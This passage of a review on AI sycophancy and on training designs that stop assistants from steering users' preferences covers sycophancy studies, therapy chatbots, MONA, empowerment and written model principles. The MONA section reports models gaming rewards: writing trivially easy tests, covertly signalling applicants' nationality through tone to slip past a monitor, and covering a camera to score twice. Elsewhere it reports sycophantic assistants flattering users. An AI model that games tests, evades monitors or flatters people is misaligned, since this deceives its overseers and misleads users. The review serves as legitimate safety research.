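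People who used the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral model, though they spent no less time with others. They seem to have been less satisfied because they compared other people with the AI. Users of the neutral model felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while the gap for users of the sycophantic model was only 0.13. By the end of the study, users of the sycophantic model were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to their friends and family.

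A drop of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure only as exploratory. It is also unclear how sycophancy affects people's view of a conflict. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict the finding about repairing conflicts, since someone can understand a friend's position and still not feel like apologising. But it counts against the simplest explanation, that flattery turns people against each other.

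People often choose sycophantic AI when they can. Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three styles without labels and pick one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say its advice was objective. A company that let users choose their assistant's style would therefore still give many of them a sycophantic one.

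### Therapy chatbots and other benefits

The clearest benefits come from chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people practise changing unhelpful thoughts and habits. These chatbots are designed to change their users, but people use them for that purpose.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines trials that compared such chatbots with control groups. In ten studies with 1,301 people, the chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than the control conditions. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user ended up less depressed than about 66% of the control group. This improvement is worthwhile and about twice as large as the loss of social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, though the two outcomes are hard to compare. The results varied a good deal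 between trials, and the true average effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.62 standard deviations.

For anxiety, eight studies with 1,161 people found practically no benefit, with an average difference of 0.03 standard deviations. An average benefit above about 0.15 is unlikely. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports a similar pattern across 14 studies, with consistent short-term improvements in depression and mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot, depression fell by about 0.44 standard deviations more among students who used Woebot for two weeks than among students who only received information. The chatbot was therefore better than reading material, which matters to someone who cannot get an appointment, but the trial does not show that it was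 as good as a human therapist.

These results may not apply to assistants like ChatGPT or Claude. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* that most reviews have covered older chatbots, which follow fixed rules or retrieve stored replies. Such a chatbot is unlikely to improvise praise for a user's delusions, but it also can't respond to much that its designers didn't foresee. Few studies have directly compared these chatbots with ones based on large language models, as Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*. Trials of the newer kind have begun. *The Digital Mirror* describes one by Heinz and colleagues with 210 patients, but treatment lasted a month, which is too short to show whether patients come to depend on the chatbot.

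General-purpose assistants have also done some measurable good. In Sabour and colleagues' trial, people with emotional problems moved to the best option in 28% of cases after talking to the helpful version, and to a harmful one in 13%. For purchases, moves to the best option and to a harmful one were almost equally common, so instructing the assistant to be helpful did not guarantee good advice. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, warm versions improved people's mood after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones did, but the effect faded over the weeks.

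Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people often follow a chatbot's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. However, Sharma and colleagues report that Luettgau's team found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. But advice can be useful without raising a well-being score. If an assistant had helped Dana get her €60 back, she would have been better off, but a questionnaire a month later would probably not have shown it.

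## Designs meant to help people without steering them

Alice's first assistant had an incentive to soothe her because its objective counted her opinion after it had soothed her. Carroll and colleagues compare five objectives that might remove such incentives. These objectives change whose values determine the score, reduce how far ahead the system plans, or restrict what it may do. None works well in every example.

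### Whose values should count

A system could score each step by the values the person would have held at that moment if it had done nothing. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories then earns the system nothing, because the values it gave him are not used in the scoring. Bob's values can still develop naturally, whereas scoring everything by his initial values would not allow this. But if his friends would have converted him by the spring anyway, the system earns points from then on for feeding him conspiracy material. It also gets no credit for helping him turn out better than he would have alone. The method also fails Derek, who would go on wanting to be a poet if left alone, so the assistant still pushes him into a life he will dislike.

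Under a stricter objective, the system may please Bob as he is at each moment, but only if his cognitive states develop exactly as they would have without the system. This rules out influence by definition, including teaching, therapy and the encouragement that Alice asked for. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best remaining policy is to do nothing.

A system that looks only one step ahead protects Bob if he starts with his original views. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, showing him conspiracy material always ranks above doing nothing, so the system shows it at every step and he stays converted. Such a system also chooses clickbait over ordinary news, and it is less useful because it cannot plan.

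Developers could instead pick one set of values and use it throughout. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have a machine act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The hard part is deciding which values to use. Even a good choice doesn't prevent Derek's problem, since pursuing one set of values can require turning the person into someone who rejects those values.

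The last objective allows a policy only if every version of the person scores it at least as high as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. Suppose it shows Bob k pieces of conspiracy material over three steps. The two Bobs would give these totals:

Original Bob = 30 − 110k

Converted Bob = −300 + 200k

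Doing nothing scores 30 by the original Bob's standards and −300 by the converted Bob's. Each piece of material shown adds 200 points to the converted Bob's score but takes 110 from the original Bob's, so showing even one piece breaks the rule. The system therefore does nothing, although the converted Bob would hate that.

The table shows the best policy over three steps under each objective.

| Objective | Bob starts with his original views | Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
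|---|---|---|
| Score by the values he would have had anyway | Do nothing | Show one more piece, then stop |
| Forbid any departure from his natural course | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Look one step ahead | Do nothing | Keep showing the material |
| Always use the original Bob's values | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Act only if no version of him loses | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Doing nothing seems right for Bob. But the numbers are the same for Diana, who is tired and on her couch, so an AI following any of the five objectives would leave her there unless its developers gave priority to the values she has when she is energetic.

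The rule that no version may lose does allow some help. Suppose the system could also show Bob football results, which the original Bob scores at 15 and the converted Bob at −50. Both prefer this to the system doing nothing, so it shows him football. But every version of Bob the system could produce has a veto, including versions who will never exist. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would probably recommend doing nothing in many real situations, because doing nothing always passes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is very cautious, and suggest that if no useful action passes, developers might ask whether to build the system at all.

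### Removing the credit for changing someone

Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective keeps the system's ordinary reward but removes the part that comes from changing the person's preferences. Designers first choose a default behaviour for the system and estimate how the person's preferences would develop under it. They then score the system's actual behaviour as though the preferences had developed that way, while counting its other effects as usual.

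In their illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary reinforcement learner pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective scores the robot as if the person were still standing there, so pushing them gains nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, however, the robot takes the short path and has no reason to pull them out.

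The same calculation removes the reward for soothing Alice. With her worry held at its starting level, ten evenings of burgers no longer score higher than ten healthy dinners. But the assistant would also get no credit for welcome changes, such as teaching her to enjoy vegetables.

Farquhar and colleagues tested it on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which readers grow more interested in whatever they see. They tried three estimates of how readers' tastes would have developed. One simulated random recommendations, another assumed a slight drift towards each reader's favourite topic, and the third kept tastes as they were. All three slowed the change in readers' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, rotating recommenders among audiences, at first reduced the change but eventually increased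 it. The rotation made the recommenders more accurate, so they showed readers their favourite topics more often.

Tastes drifted under every method, even under random recommendations. Removing the incentive to steer people is therefore enough only if their preferences are stable, meaning that ordinary side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions, but the researchers cannot prove this. If the articles that most interest a reader also radicalise him, a recommender with no incentive to steer him would still radicalise him by serving his present tastes.

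The method also requires estimating what the person would have wanted if the system had behaved differently, which nobody can observe. When the interaction has several steps, experiments alone generally can't provide this estimate, so designers have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. In the news study, the researchers wrote the simulation themselves. For Alice, designers would need a believable model of how her attitude to her illness would develop over months.

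### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A system that looks one step ahead can't plan to exploit someone's trust later, but it can't plan a course of treatment either. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the planning while removing most of the opportunity for exploitation. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training adjusts each action to increase this sum:

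Reward for the action = immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person or another model, but must judge the action without seeing how it turns out. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the action with all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, a message that wins Alice's trust gets no credit for the high ratings she gives three weeks later, and it scores well only if the overseer thinks it will help her.

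The researchers tested this in three artificial settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward if the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, for example by giving them all the same answer. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs.

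In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor detected almost none of this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its results.

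The third setting was a grid in which a program earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game after the first block, so programs that planned far enough ahead covered the camera with one block and scored twice. The MONA program pushed in a single block and stopped. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the program had to plan somewhat further ahead to do the task, but they could often still find a planning range that worked without leading it to cheat.

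The results depend on not basing approval on outcomes. In one version of the loan test, the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The model went back to covertly signalling the applicant's nationality through the tone of the rewrite, because this led the copy to make the rewarded decision.

None of these tests involved changing a person's values, and MONA does not prevent some important kinds of steering. It cannot stop a model from flattering someone in a single reply if the overseer likes flattery. Ordinary RLHF on single replies already optimizes only one step ahead, so MONA would add little there. The model still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer into approving. If the overseer thinks reassurance is always kind, MONA will train Alice's assistant to reassure her.

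Training with MONA also limits a system's abilities. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have rated the move poorly, so a program trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. The researchers think this loss of ability may be acceptable for systems whose plans people cannot follow, but they do not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

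### Widening what a person can do

Assistance games have a machine infer what the person wants. Another line of research leaves her goal alone and tries to increase her ability to reach whatever goal she has. Its measure, called empowerment, comes from information theory:

Empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S)

A is the sequence of actions a person takes and S is the situation she ends up in. Their mutual information, I(A; S), measures how much an observer can learn about where she ends up from knowing her actions. Her empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S) over all the ways she could choose her actions. If she can reliably reach any of four rooms, her empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits. Opening the way to four more rooms raises it to 3 bits. A second door to a room she can already reach adds nothing, and if the doors open at random whatever she does, her empowerment is zero.

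*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with inferring goals. In one simulation, a person was hemmed in by four heavy blocks at the centre of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person was going.

| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
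| Infer the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infer the goal with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increase the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred a goal sometimes put a block on top of the person's actual goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence about what they wanted. The empowering assistant avoided this problem, but the person took longer to reach the goal. Du and colleagues acknowledge that inferring the goal works better when a machine can tell what someone wants.

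They also tested the idea on 20 people playing a computer game where the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot that couldn't see the flags shared the controls. Computing empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the researchers gave the copilot a bonus when random moves from the craft's current position would lead to widely varying places. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. The bonus made the craft steadier and easier to steer. But when the researchers gave it too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing, since a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

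*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), made the idea practical in larger settings, including a cooperative cooking game. Their measure, effective empowerment, is based on how the person actually behaves instead of the best way she could behave. They prove that increasing it over a long enough period guarantees a minimum level of average reward for the person. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, and that people can eventually reach any situation. Human needs are not spread evenly, because some outcomes, such as having food and company, matter to almost everybody, while many others matter to almost nobody.

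The effective version can also reward an assistant for disrupting people's habits. If someone always orders the same dinner, an observer learns nothing new from her order, so it contributes zero to the measure. An assistant that could influence her habits could raise its score by making her choices less predictable, whether or not she liked her routine. An assistant that doesn't infer what people want may therefore still change what they want.

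Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the principle to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part where the assistant guessed their intentions wrongly. The researchers trained an assistant to write only the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. A language model estimates the probability of each next piece of text, and the training example ends before the combined probability falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next four pieces have probabilities of 98%, 95%, 90% and 50%. Multiplying them one at a time gives 98%, 93%, 84% and 42%, so the assistant learns to suggest three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

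Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit. They did not know which was which.

| | Empowering assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

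People preferred the empowering assistant, although they accepted fewer suggestions from it, about 17 each compared with 21 from the other assistant. This is encouraging for a system trained without human ratings, but the sample was small and the tasks were programming puzzles with a clear right answer.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that assistants could later take predictable actions on people's behalf in areas other than code. People usually don't mind handing over the predictable parts of coding, but this approach could work badly for Ben. His most predictable action at eleven at night is to open his feed, so an assistant trained this way would open it for him, even though this may be the habit he most wants to change.

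Alice's case shows that giving people more options can conflict with meeting their needs. By asking her assistant to refuse fast food, she gave up an option to protect her health. An assistant that maximised her options would offer her the burgers again. Parents, monks and people who lock away their phones also close off possibilities on purpose. Sen and Nussbaum value people's opportunities too, but they argue about which opportunities matter. Empowerment measures the number of distinguishable futures open to a person, regardless of whether any of them includes access to a doctor.

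Giving one person more options can also leave others with fewer. For example, an office scheduling assistant could book all the best meeting rooms for one manager. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a second person in grid worlds like Du and colleagues' and trained the assistant to empower only the first. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the set-up, the bystander had less control than with a reference assistant that had not learned to favour anyone. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and the rate depended heavily on the objective, so designers may be able to reduce it.

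### Reasons and later judgement

Empowerment ignores what people want, while most other designs use their choices or ratings. A third approach is to ask people for the reasons behind their choices. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024) tried this in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*. A chatbot asked people how an AI system should answer a difficult question, such as a request for advice about an abortion, and then what they would pay attention to if they faced such a choice themselves. It turned each answer into a short description of a value. Other participants judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would have become wiser. These judgements link the values into a "moral graph". A model can then use the values that people consider wisest for a given situation.

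They tested the process with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the resulting graph was fair. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, though no one had appointed those people as experts.

A standard of this kind would help Alice because it doesn't depend on her mood. Her assistant can make her content, but it can't easily change what hundreds of other people have said about advising someone who is ill. Relying on other people's answers is a drawback if her values are unusual. The interview may also shape the answers, since people often work out what they value while being asked. The trial tested a way of collecting values, so it did not show that a model trained on them would steer people less.

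*Position*, by Ashton Anderson and colleagues, proposes relying on people's later judgement. Companies would offer at least one opt-in mode, trained and tested for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would also choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

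The paper gives the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a love interest's ambiguous signals. Each comforting answer may be reasonable by itself, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. It describes three ways to train for the longer term, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Reward features of single replies that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the person tolerate uncertainty or consider another point of view.
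- Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, and use its predictions as rewards along the way.
- Follow people up over time and prefer whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

Follow-ups days or weeks later could use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Anderson and colleagues accept that this raises privacy problems and produces noisy data, and they want people to opt in and share as little as possible. They argue that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives and gets less scrutiny. They respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode and can leave it, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. They have not yet tested the proposal in an experiment.

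The soothed Alice has no regrets to report, so a follow-up would need to ask about her health as well as her feelings. The proposal also conflicts with the advice from the MONA experiments. Rewarding outcomes gives a system credit for everything that led to them, including changes in the person who fills in the questionnaire. Keeping outcomes out of training avoids this, but then the system can learn only what the overseer already believes is good for people. A company could reduce the problem by using follow-ups only to evaluate a finished model, as long as it did not keep choosing whichever model scored best.

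*Constructive Alignment* adds limits on how a system may change someone while it tries to improve her well-being. It proposes five:

- **Inner coherence:** the system must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, she must not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences may move only so far from where they would have been under some baseline, such as a human tutor.
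- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that affect her preferences must not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The assistant that soothes Alice passes the second test, because she approves by the end. It would fail the fourth if it made her underestimate the danger to her health, but not if she understood the risk and had merely stopped caring. It might fail the third, depending on where the designers set the limit on total influence. The paper defines total influence as the sum of her daily distances from the baseline, so a shift of 2 units uses up 60 units of the limit if it lasts 30 days and 730 if it lasts a year. The rule therefore counts a lasting change more heavily than a passing one, even when the change is something like giving up smoking.

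The paper recognises this difficulty. Comparing people with how they would have developed alone is a poor guide when that development would have included addiction or the effects of discrimination, and according to the paper, a system may have to intervene in such cases. Someone must then say which changes count as improvements. That person can write the answer into the mathematics, where others can criticise it, but the mathematics does not supply it. The paper reports no experiments, and nobody can yet measure a person's preferences precisely enough to enforce such a budget.

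### Written principles

Developers also describe in ordinary language how their models should treat people. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training. OpenAI regularly revises its equivalent, the Model Spec. Developers can use such a document, unlike a reward function, to distinguish honest encouragement from a guilt trip. The mathematical versions of Bob and Diana lack this information.

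The constitution tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's reasoning. If Claude would not be comfortable telling a person how it is influencing her, the constitution says, something has probably gone wrong. Thaler and Sunstein similarly demand that governments use only nudges they could defend in public, but Claude has to apply its test in private. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not use it to manipulate users against their own interests. Dana's phone company would therefore have been allowed to limit Claude to discussing phone bills, but not to make it flatter her into giving up her €60.

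The Model Spec tells OpenAI's models not to pursue an agenda of their own or steer users towards one, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. A separate rule forbids sycophancy. It matters for Alice because an assistant that soothes her just to please her has no obvious agenda, so the first rule might not cover it.

The documents differ more on dependence. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude can write a program for someone who only wants it to work, but should help differently if she has said she wants to learn. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also helping her find support elsewhere. Since its October 2025 revision, the Model Spec has had a section on users' ties to the real world, which says the assistant should not encourage isolation or emotional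 reliance on AI. OpenAI's rule is easier to check in a transcript. Anthropic's covers more cases, but it brings back the problem that Alice may endorse different things on reflection when she is worried than after she has been soothed.

Writing down a principle does not ensure that training will make a model follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released a GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw for sycophancy. *SpecEval* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own documents, using the developers' own models as judges. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The test is fairly lenient, since a model acting as judge may overlook faults it shares with the model being tested.

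There is little evidence about the effects of the new constitution. The 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied date from December 2025, before Anthropic published the constitution. Anthropic later measured a drop in sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5, but it changes many things between models, so the constitution may not have caused the drop. Anthropic could repeat Sharma and colleagues' count on newer models. To find out whether the constitution caused any improvement, it would also have to train two models that differ only in whether the constitution includes the passages on manipulation and dependence, and compare how they behave when users don't notice that anything is wrong.
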